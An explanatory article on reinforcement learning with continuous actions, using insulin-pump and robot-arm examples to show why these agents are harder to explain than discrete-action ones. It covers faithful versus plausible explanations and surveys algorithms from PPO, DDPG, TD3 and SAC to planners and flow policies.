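# Continuous actions in reinforcement learning for medicine and robotics, and why they are harder to explain than discrete ones

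## What a continuous action is, and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, observes what happens next and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in board games such as Go, where the agent chooses each move from a finite list of legal moves. Actions chosen from a finite list are called discrete. An insulin pump might instead need a rate, such as 1.3 units per hour, and a robot arm might need a speed for each joint. These actions are called continuous because each is a real number or a vector of real numbers.

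Modern agents usually compute their actions with deep neural networks, whose workings people cannot directly interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make such agents understandable, and much of the field developed around discrete actions. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) write that extracting a readable rule from a trained agent is "particularly challenging when the action space is continuous". They also cite a legal reason to try, since Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include information relevant to explaining its output.

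### An insulin pump and a robot arm

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as medication. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing with a sensor that measures glucose, a controller that computes an infusion rate, and a pump that delivers the insulin. In *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas*, Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto (2026) trained such a controller on ten simulated adults. Their setup illustrates most of the basic vocabulary.

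The *state* is the information on which the agent acts, here the latest glucose reading and the current infusion rate. The *action* is a new rate, anywhere from 0 to 0.15 units per minute. The *reward* is 1 for each three-minute step at which the reading is between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, plus an extra term that favours leaving the rate unchanged for longer. An *episode* is one complete run, which lasts 48 hours (960 steps) unless glucose goes so far out of range that the run stops early.

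Those two numbers give the controller only partial information about the patient's state. The simulated body has 13 changing quantities, including the glucose still in the stomach and the insulin still under the skin, and the controller gets a noisy reading of only one of them. Researchers call what the agent receives an *observation* when they need to distinguish it from the full state. A correct explanation of the controller's output cannot cite the patient's lunch as an input, because lunch affects the controller only through the glucose reading.

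The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Insulin dosing has to account for distant rewards because a dose under the skin can take hours to absorb and clear.

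A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, written a = π(s). Some policies give a single action for each state, and others give a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Agents rarely have the true Q-function, so they learn an estimate of it, called the *critic*.

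Controlling a robot arm involves the same elements, but more of each. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies in simulation to pick up a red block with a seven-jointed Franka Emika Panda arm, then ran them on the real arm. Every 40 milliseconds, the policy receives a 64 × 64 colour image from a camera on the wrist, the positions and speeds of the joints, the state of the grip, the height of the hand and its own previous action. It outputs eight numbers between −1 and 1, seven for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. Four terms are added together to score its progress (block near its target, gripper near the block, no collision with the floor, block lifted), and the policy receives a reward only for improving on its best total so far in the episode.

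Some arm policies work without a camera image. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) gave their policy as few as 13 numbers, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from it. The action is a vector of seven small changes in joint angle. In its simplest version, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, doubled during a collision.

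A policy's outputs are seldom what the machine finally does. As Azimi and colleagues put it, "the actuator gives them meaning". In one of the four schemes they compared, each number is a target speed for a joint, and the simulated motor applies a torque proportional to the gap between that target and the current speed. In another, the number is a change in joint angle. For the picking task, they multiplied the target speeds by 1.0 in simulation and by 0.20 on the real arm, so an output of 0.5 sets a target speed on the real arm that is one-fifth of the speed in simulation.

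Insulin controllers can have a similar layer. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes one that converts a network output a, between −1 and 1, into an insulin rate of I_max × e^(η(a − 1)), where I_max is the patient's maximum rate and η sets the steepness of the curve. Equal steps in a multiply the rate by equal factors instead of adding equal amounts, so an input that accounts for half of the change in a may not account for half of the change in insulin. An explanation of a continuous action therefore has to specify whether it is about the network's output or the value that output is converted into.

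### Choosing from a list and outputting a number

Suppose a pump offered only four settings: 0, 1, 2 and 3 units per hour. An agent could estimate Q for each and choose the setting with the highest value. Explaining why it chose 2 would mean comparing 2 with only three alternatives. The possible states would also fall into regions within which the agent always picks the same setting. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses such regions to explain discrete actions. It finds the connected neighbourhood of states in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that alter the action.

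A pump that accepts any rate has no short list of alternatives to compare with the chosen rate. Almost any change in the glucose reading also changes the rate a little, so there is usually no range of readings around the current one over which the action stays the same. This is one of several reasons why methods for discrete actions do not carry over directly. Unlike "left" and "right" at a junction, however, rates have distances between them, so 2.6 is close to 2.5 and far from 0. It also makes sense to ask how much the rate would rise for each extra mg/dL of glucose.

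The distinction between continuous and discrete actions is not always clear, because a continuous output can control an on-off decision. The eighth output of the picking policy is a real number, but on the real arm the gripper normally closes if that number is below −0.2, opens if it is 0.9 or more, and otherwise stays as it is.

### The toy infusion controller

A very small example makes the later arguments easier to check by hand. Let a pump follow this rule:

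rate = 0.02 × (glucose − 120) + 0.5 × (glucose change), clipped to 0–5 units per hour

Glucose is in mg/dL, and the change is the difference from the previous reading. "Clipped" means the controller replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 5 with 5. The rule and its numbers are invented, and nobody should use them to dose insulin.

| Glucose | Change | From the level | From the change | Rate delivered |
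|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 175 | +3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 120 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 (clipped from −0.5) |
| 330 | +2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5 (clipped from 5.2) |

The toy controller's form comes from real insulin controllers. The review *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes one main family of closed-loop controllers, called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which adjust insulin using three quantities: the distance of glucose from its target, the accumulated distance over time, and the rate of change. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* gives the full formula, with the rate of change estimated from readings five minutes apart. The toy controller uses the distance and the rate of change but omits the accumulated distance. Ikemoto and colleagues found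 that a well-tuned PID controller kept glucose in range for about as much of the time as their trained neural network policy did.

### Kinds of explanation

Researchers do not agree on how to sort explanations of reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: the whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, add behaviours, by which they mean patterns of actions across many episodes. A pump repeatedly giving too much insulin at night would be an example.

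A *local* explanation covers a single decision, and a *global* one describes the whole policy. For the toy controller at glucose 200 and change +2, "1.6 units from the level and 1.0 from the rise" is a local explanation. The formula is a global one, and anyone who has it can work out the local explanation for any state. Local explanations are not always enough to work out the formula, because even a thousand of them from states in the middle of the range would not show that the rate stops rising at 5.

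Explanations also differ in when they arise. The toy controller is *intrinsically* interpretable because people can read the exact rule it runs. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after training and describes a policy that people cannot read. One common post-hoc method is to fit a *surrogate policy*, a simpler model that imitates the trained one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fit sets of if-then rules, each with its own linear formula for the action. They measure *fidelity*, how closely the surrogate's actions match the original's, by an error such as the mean squared difference. If a large network computed exactly the same function as the toy controller, three such rules would reproduce it: output 0, apply the formula, or output 5.

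Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, so a policy should not be treated as explained just because it is readable. Their example is attention, a component of language networks. Many researchers read attention weights as explanations until later work cast doubt on that reading.

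### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what determines the policy's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate because an explanation can easily have one property without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on it.

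If a display next to the pump explained the toy controller's rate of 2.6 units per hour as "rate raised because the patient is digesting a meal", a clinician might well accept it, since glucose is high and rising and meals have that effect. But the rule has no input for meals. It would deliver the same rate to a patient who had fasted all day, given the same glucose and the same change. A duller but faithful explanation would be "rate raised because glucose is 80 above 120 and still rising".

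Two recent proposals make this testable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The meal explanation fails this test because it leads the observer to expect a lower rate for the fasting patient. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) counts a claim as directly verifiable if running the model on a concrete input can show whether it is true. "Without the rise, the rate would be 1.6" is directly verifiable because one can set the change to 0 and run the rule.

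Faithfulness is a matter of degree for any model more complicated than the toy example. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

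There is also no single agreed measure of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take three accepted measures and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They consider only outputs for which "higher" means stronger support, such as the probability of a predicted class, and note that other numerical outputs would first need a decision about which changes count in an explanation's favour. A dose would need such a decision, because if hiding an input raises the dose, it is not obvious whether that counts for or against the explanation.

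Real systems can also give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Some driving policies write out their reasoning before they output a continuous action, a path given as a series of coordinates. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 driving scenes to compare two versions of one such model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version often predicted better paths even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Good driving is therefore poor evidence for the accompanying text, though this result does not prove that the text had no effect on the path. Sarkar's insulin controller is a language model that outputs a dose with a rationale. Sarkar likewise does not treat the rationale as evidence of safety, and a separate layer of fixed rules checks every dose before the pump delivers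 it.

### Why this dose, and would another have been better?

People asking for an explanation often want to know both why the policy output an action and whether another action would have been better. The first question is about the policy, while the second is about the world and what "better" means, and the methods for answering them are quite different.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the turn. But the route to the left is just as long, so the sign doesn't affect the distance travelled. The signs also show distances. The car ignores these distances, so they don't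 explain how it drives, but a passenger could use them to predict how far there is to go.

For the toy controller, we can fully answer the question about the policy: 1.6 units of the dose come from the glucose level and 1.0 from its rise. But the formula doesn't show whether 2.0 units would have been better for the patient. Answering that requires a reward and either a model of the patient's body or a Q-function learned from experience. Under the basic in-range reward of Ikemoto and colleagues, readings of 190 and 400 both get 0, so a dose that lowers glucose from 400 to 190 gets no reward until the reading falls to 180, even though a doctor would consider that drop an improvement.

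In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) take a simulated patient's record of glucose and insulin and look for a different sequence of doses, as close as possible to the original, that would have received a higher reward. In their example, the original hour scores 12.8 and the best alternative scores 13.7. This comparison could help a clinician review a treatment plan, but it doesn't explain why the controller chose the original doses. An explanation of that choice could be completely faithful even if the doses were a mistake.

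### The question

The toy controller and the robot arm both have continuous actions, but anyone can explain the toy controller's output by hand calculation. The robot arm has eight outputs at once, thousands of pixels as input, a neural network connecting them, and rewards that may arrive many steps after the movement that led to them. Agents that play Go are also opaque, although they choose from a list of discrete moves. Which difficulties come from the action being continuous, and which come from long horizons, many dimensions or large networks?

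## Algorithms that learn continuous actions

Continuous actions cause difficulty during training, before anyone asks for an explanation. Q-learning, a standard method for discrete actions since the early 1990s, learns an estimate of Q for every action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It improves each estimate Q(s, a) by moving it towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′. With four pump settings, finding the maximum takes four evaluations of Q. If the pump accepts any rate from 0 to 5 units per hour, the agent has to solve an optimisation problem each time it acts or computes a target. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, judged this too slow to be practical with large neural networks.

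Suppose that an agent is learning to run the toy pump and that, at glucose 200 and change +2, its critic happens to be

Q(s, a) = 10 − (a − 2.6)²

The best rate here is clearly 2.6, but a real critic is a neural network that takes the state and the action as inputs. Its values can have many peaks, and no formula gives the highest one. An engineer can divide the range of actions into levels and go back to Q-learning, but this loses some precision. Other algorithms keep the action continuous. They differ in which parts still run after training, and therefore in what needs to be explained.

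### Gaussian policies and PPO

Policy gradient methods avoid the maximisation by learning a probability distribution over actions. The agent draws actions from the distribution, sees how they turn out and makes the better ones more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of how to change the network's weights θ:

g = average of ∇θ log πθ(a | s) × Â

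The symbol ∇θ means the gradient, the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The advantage is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state.

For a continuous action, the distribution is usually a Gaussian (a bell curve). The network outputs its mean μ, and a standard deviation σ sets its width. The gradient with respect to the mean is A × (a − μ)/σ², where a is the sampled action and A is its estimated advantage, so the agent can update the policy without searching for the best action. Suppose the pump's policy has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent draws a rate of 2.5. If the advantage is +1, the gradient is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and training raises the mean, whereas an advantage of −1 would lower it.

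Several updates on the same data can push the policy too far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, limits this. Let ρ be the new probability density of the drawn action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the update has made a good action 1.2 times as likely. In the pump example, that happens when the mean has moved from 2.0 to about 2.1. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for an update that makes a bad action more likely.

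Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

PPO learns a mean and a spread for each action dimension, and both need explaining. Explaining why the mean rate is 2.6 does not explain why the rate varies by about 0.5 around it, so an explanation that covers only the mean is incomplete unless the engineer switches off the randomness after training. PPO's critic does not help judge whether another dose would have been better, because it estimates the value of a state, V(s), and does not take an action as input.

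PPO is now nine years old and still in use. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues write in *FastTD3* (2025) that practitioners have mostly relied on it to train deployable robot policies, because it learns very fast when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel. Its main drawback is that it needs fresh data from the current policy for each round of updates.

### Following the critic's slope: DDPG and TD3

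If the critic takes the action as an input, training can use its slope. In 2014, Silver and colleagues published the deterministic policy gradient, which trains an actor that outputs one action per state:

∇φ J = average of ∇a Q(s, a) × ∇φ πφ(s), with the slope taken at a = πφ(s)

J is the expected return and φ stands for the actor's weights. The first factor is how much Q would rise for a small increase in the action. The second is how much each weight affects the action. For the toy critic, the slope is −2(a − 2.6). If the actor outputs 2.0, the slope is +1.2 and training raises the rate. If it outputs 3.0, the slope is −0.8 and training lowers the rate. The distances between continuous actions make learning easier here.

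The method is closely related to the Gaussian one. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) describes Silver and colleagues' proof that many ordinary policy gradients approach the deterministic gradient as the policy's variance shrinks to zero.

Lillicrap and colleagues made the idea work with deep networks in an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). A *replay buffer* stores past transitions so that the agent can learn from them later. *Target networks*, slowly changing copies of the actor and critic, compute the critic's training targets so that those targets don't shift abruptly as the critic learns. Because the actor has no randomness, the agent adds noise to its actions during training to explore. With one set of hyperparameters (settings that the engineer chooses), DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks.

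They also compared the critic's estimates with the returns that the agent actually collected. The two agreed on simple tasks, but the estimates were worse on harder tasks, even where the policies were still good. A policy can be good despite poor estimates because the actor uses only the critic's slope. Adding 100 to every value of the toy critic would leave every slope, and therefore the actor's update, unchanged. If a display showed the critic's value to justify a dose, that value could be badly wrong about the expected outcome even when the dose was sensible.

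Errors in the critic can also mislead the actor. Training moves the actor towards whatever actions the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured this in DDPG by averaging the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and comparing them with returns from 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high. Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), trains two critics towards the same target:

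y = r + γ min(Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã)), where ã = π′(s′) + clipped noise

The primes on Q and π mark target networks. Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts the upward bias. The noise smooths the target, so a narrow and probably spurious peak in the critic has less influence and similar actions get similar values. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic's estimates more time to stabilize.

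The benefit of each change varied by task. Removing the minimum of the two critics cut the average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from the full algorithm's 4,185 to 850, but slightly raised it on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, from 9,533 to 9,793. Removing smoothing made almost no difference on Ant but cut the return on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 3,305 to 2,393.

TD3 produces the simplest kind of policy to explain, a function that gives one fixed output vector per state, like the toy controller's formula but far more complicated. Its critics take an action as input, so they can estimate the value of 2.0 units as well as 2.6. However, the two critics can disagree, and the actor follows the slope of only the first. Fujimoto and colleagues also accept that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates may push them too low, since they consider this much less harmful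 than overestimation. That is reasonable for training, but it means that nobody should read the estimates as neutral forecasts.

Seo and colleagues recently sped up TD3 with FastTD3, which keeps the algorithm but runs many simulations in parallel, updates on 32,768 transitions at a time, and uses a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. It solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor, whereas earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks from the same benchmark after 48 hours. The team also ran a policy on a real humanoid robot.

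In one of their experiments, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk with PPO and with FastTD3, using the same reward function. PPO produced a natural gait, while FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit to deploy. Stronger penalties fixed FastTD3's gait, but PPO trained on the new reward walked too slowly. The suspected cause is that researchers had tuned the original reward for PPO. Whatever the cause, the reward alone cannot explain how the robot moves its arms if another algorithm trained on the same reward produces different movements.

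### Rewarding randomness: SAC

Soft actor-critic (SAC), also from 2018, combines a random policy with a critic that takes actions as input. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add a bonus to the reward at each step, so the agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) + αH(π(· | s))

H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and α is a "temperature" that sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus encourages exploration and discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The actor learns by minimising the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a), where Q is again the lower of two critics' estimates.

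A Gaussian can produce any number, but a pump or motor has limits. SAC therefore squashes the draw. In the notation of *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the action is

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ξ)

where ξ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Both the mean and the spread depend on the state.

In SAC, a wide spread of actions can indicate that the critic's value estimate depends little on the exact rate in a given state. For a given critic, the ideal policy gives each action a density proportional to e^(Q/α). If we ignore the squashing, the toy critic leads to a Gaussian centred on 2.6 with a standard deviation of √(α/2), which is 0.1 when α = 0.02. If the critic were four times flatter, with Q = 10 − 0.25(a − 2.6)², the centre would stay the same and the standard deviation would double to 0.2.

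The spread scales with the temperature, which SAC adjusts during training to keep the average entropy near a target. Haarnoja and colleagues set that target to minus the number of action dimensions, which doesn't depend on the patient, so it would be a mistake to present the spread as the controller's medical uncertainty. The critic's values also include the entropy bonuses expected at later steps, so they are not pure estimates of return.

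The squashing also complicates explanations because the same change inside the network has much less effect on the pump when the output is near its limit. Suppose a rise in glucose adds 0.5 to the number inside the tanh. If that number was 0, the output rises from 0 to 0.46. If it was 2, the output rises from 0.964 to 0.987, about a twentieth as much. The toy controller's clipping has a similar effect, but it happens abruptly at the limit instead of gradually.

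SAC was evaluated using the mean action instead of one drawn at random. With the mean action, each state again has a single output to explain, and the spread of the action distribution no longer affects what the machine does.

Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC beat DDPG, PPO and TD3 by a large margin on the harder tasks, but Fujimoto and colleagues, using an earlier version of SAC, had found TD3 well ahead. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends SAC with a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (Capone, Falorsi and colleagues, 2026) builds SAC's mean action as a weighted sum of simpler actions. Changing the weights by hand systematically changed the direction and speed of a simulated four-legged robot.

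### Searching at decision time

The maximisation that Lillicrap and colleagues avoided can be fast enough if an approximate answer will do. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a critic and no actor to train robot arms to grasp objects. To choose an action, the program draws 64 candidates, scores each with the critic, and fits a Gaussian to the best six. It then draws 64 more from that Gaussian and repeats the process. On the toy critic, the first round would keep the six rates closest to 2.6, and the second round's candidates would cluster around them.

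QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system, uses a search to choose actions, partly because its critic has several peaks. Reaching towards either of two objects can have a high value, while reaching for the gap between them has a low one. After training on more than 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots, the system succeeded in 96% of grasps on new objects. Its actions were partly discrete, since they combined continuous hand movements with commands to open the gripper, close it or end the episode.

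An explanation here must cover both a critic and a search. The search helps by producing a list of alternatives with their scores, which a continuous action normally lacks. For example, an explanation can show that the program evaluated 1.9 units and scored it 0.49 below 2.6. But the list is only a sample, so it omits any good action the program never drew, and a second run from the same state can give a slightly different result.

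TD-MPC2 extends the search to sequences of actions. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train a *world model*, a set of networks that predict what an action will lead to. One network compresses the observation into a list of numbers z, another predicts the next z after an action, and a third predicts the reward. The planner draws many sequences of H actions and scores each by

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

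R is the predicted reward, and the final term is the critic's estimate of the reward after the planned steps. The planner shifts its Gaussian towards the best action sequences and samples new ones, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The agent then executes only the first action and plans again at the next step.

TD-MPC2 used one set of hyperparameters to outperform earlier methods across 104 simulated tasks, some with 39 action dimensions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but notes that robustness and reliability in deployment are open problems.

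Explaining a dose by TD-MPC2's plan ("2.6 units now, then 2.0, then 1.5, because this sequence keeps glucose in range") has several limitations. The later actions in the plan may never happen, since the agent replans at every step. The model predicts z and the reward but never converts z back into an observation, so there is no predicted glucose curve to show a clinician. Each search also starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step, so the same reading can lead to different actions depending on that plan. An explanation that cites only the current reading is therefore incomplete.

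TD-MPC2 contains an actor, a network that suggests some of the candidate action sequences in its search. Explaining only the actor would be convenient, but it would leave out the search. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) tests how much the two differ by comparing the full planner, the built-in actor alone, and a small new network trained to imitate the planner.

| Task set | Full planner | Built-in actor alone | Imitating network |
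|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, locomotion and manipulation (return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World, manipulation (% success) | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| MyoSuite, simulated muscles (% success) | 40 | 18 | 35 |
| ManiSkill2, manipulation (% success) | 65 | 48 | 19 |

On Meta-World, the search makes little difference to performance. On DMControl, using the actor without the search lowers the return by about a third, so the search must be changing many of the actor's actions. The ManiSkill2 figures have margins of about 40 to 55 points either way, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) also reports a gap between TD-MPC2's actor and its planner. On tasks with such a gap, an explanation that is faithful to the actor could still be wrong about the agent.

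The planner took about 14 times as long per step as the actor on DMControl. Goh and colleagues reduce this time by using the imitating network in familiar states and the planner in unfamiliar ones. At one setting, their system matched the planner's return on DMControl in less than half the time per step. Anyone explaining such an agent's action must first establish whether the network or the planner produced it.

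### Diffusion and flow policies

A Gaussian has one peak, so it fits poorly when there are two good actions with a bad one between them. Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and half of the recorded demonstrations go each way. A Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of 0, and that action sends the arm into the obstacle.

Diffusion and flow policies, which use methods from image generation, can represent both options. They start from random noise and turn it into an action through repeated small corrections. Standard diffusion models describe the corrections as a random process, whereas *FlowQ* (2025) explains that flow models use a deterministic one, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise.

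Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, give a simple version. A network v learns a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which to move a partly formed action. For training, take a recorded action x₁, a random starting point x₀ and a random time t between 0 and 1. Mix them as x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. The network then learns to minimise

‖v(t, s, x_t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To act, the policy draws a random vector z and repeats the update z ← z + v(t, s, z)/M for M steps, with M = 10 by default. The final z is the action.

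In the obstacle example, a perfectly trained flow would carry every positive starting point to +1 and every negative one to −1. Given the same camera image, a draw of 0.1 sends the arm right and a draw of −0.1 sends it left, so the image doesn't determine the direction. A faithful explanation of why the arm went right is that both routes were available and the random draw selected the right one. An explanation that credited a shadow on the right side of the image would be false, even if it sounded more convincing.

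A policy that computes its action from the state and random noise can be explained in two ways. As Park and colleagues note, it is deterministic given both the state and the noise, but random given the state alone. If the noise is held fixed, methods that explain a single output still apply, and they describe how the state changes that particular action. Explaining the policy as a whole requires describing a distribution, because an average action can fall between groups of likely actions and mislead. The description has to cover which groups of actions the distribution contains, how likely each group is, and how the state changes those probabilities.

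Reinforcement learning of these policies is harder than copying demonstrations. To follow the critic's slope, training has to pass the gradient back through every refinement step, which is costly and often unstable. Flow Q-Learning avoids this by training the multi-step flow only to imitate recorded data. A separate network μ_ω turns noise into an action in one step, and it learns to minimise the average of

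−Q(s, μ_ω(s, z)) + α‖μ_ω(s, z) − μ_θ(s, z)‖²

Here μ_θ is the output of the multi-step flow, and α sets how closely the new policy must stay to the recorded behaviour (it is not SAC's temperature). The first term raises the value, and the second is the squared distance between two actions. Only the one-step network runs after training, so an explanation must still account for the random draw but not the refinement steps.

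Park and colleagues tested this method on 73 simulated tasks in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. The method was the best or nearly the best of ten on most tasks. When a four-legged robot had to move a ball, it scored 60, against 8 for the best Gaussian policy. On tasks with two cubes, it scored 29 against 12. But a Gaussian policy scored higher in the largest maze, by 26 to 9, and on a set of tasks with a robotic hand, by 59 to 52. Since the more flexible policy is harder to describe and doesn't always perform better, it seems worth checking whether a task needs it before using it.

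Another way to use the critic is to draw several actions from an imitation policy and execute the one that the critic scores highest. This resembles QT-Opt's search, except that the candidates stay close to what people or earlier controllers have done. An explanation can then identify the candidates and show why one scored highest, but it also has to account for why the imitation policy produced them.

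Work since then has concentrated on producing an action in a single step. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) learns an average velocity that covers the whole path. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns short jumps and combines them into longer ones. Another common approach, described in *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance* (2026), is to pre-train on a fixed dataset and then fine-tune through interaction. Flow Q-Learning can do this without changing its training objective, and on 15 tasks it fine-tuned better than the other methods compared. After fine-tuning, the policy's behaviour comes from both the demonstrations and the reward, and nothing in the final network shows which is responsible for a given movement.

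### Action chunks

Many recent robot policies, including flow policies, output a short sequence of actions at once, called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy runs again. This tends to make movement smoother and gives a slow network more time to compute. TD-MPC2 also produces a sequence, but the robot carries out only the first action.

Chunks multiply the number of values to explain in each decision. If the eight-output arm policy of Azimi and colleagues produced chunks of ten steps, each decision would contain 80 numbers. Explaining them separately would hide the pattern that makes them one movement, such as slowing down before contact, so a useful explanation might have to describe the shape of the whole path.

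In the middle of a chunk, the newest sensor reading has no effect on the action. If a pump computed twelve five-minute rates at 14:00, the rate it delivered at 14:55 would still be based on the 14:00 glucose reading. Even if glucose had fallen sharply since then, a faithful explanation of the 14:55 dose would have to cite that earlier reading.

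## Turning continuous actions into discrete ones, and what that costs

To avoid the difficulties of continuous actions, an engineer can divide the range into bins and let the agent choose one. This is called discretisation. The toy pump could offer 51 rates, from 0 to 5 units per hour in steps of 0.1. Q-learning would then need 51 values per state, and rounding would change the rate by at most 0.05 units per hour, so discretising a single dose loses almost no precision.

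Discretizing becomes harder as the number of controlled quantities grows, because each combination of levels is a separate action. If each of a robot arm's seven joints has three levels (full speed one way, stop, full speed the other way), there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Ten levels per joint give ten million, and the pump's 51 levels would give about 900 billion. An ordinary Q-network needs one output for every combination, and the robot would never try most of them during training.

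### A separate list for each joint

The network can instead rate the levels of each joint separately. Seven joints with ten levels then need only 70 outputs, but the engineer has to assume how the ratings combine. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, simply average them:

Q(s, a) = [Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Q_M(s, a_M)] / M

M is the number of action dimensions. Each term depends on the full state but only one action dimension. The average is highest when every term is highest, so the agent can pick the best level for each joint separately, without searching through combinations.

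They tested this with three levels per dimension on simulated robots, including a dog with 38 action dimensions. The dog's levels can be combined in more than 10¹⁸ ways, but separate lists for each dimension require only 114 outputs. The ordinary Q-network ran out of memory on the larger robots. The version with separate lists performed about as well as two leading actor-critic algorithms with continuous actions. It also worked well with 21 levels per dimension.

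Averaging prevents the critic from representing some patterns of value. Suppose two robot hands carry a tray. Moving both left or both right is safe, but moving them in opposite directions drops the tray. Under the formula, the values of (left, left) and (right, right) add up to the same total as those of (left, right) and (right, left), because both totals contain the same four terms. The critic cannot assign both safe combinations higher values than both dangerous ones.

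Seyde and colleagues tested an agent on a game with this structure. The agent did not reliably solve a one-step version with a high penalty for mismatches. It did solve a 1,000-step version in which the actions were accelerations, because the current velocity showed which direction both parts should take. Robot tasks usually resemble the longer game, which may be why such a crude assumption works so well on them.

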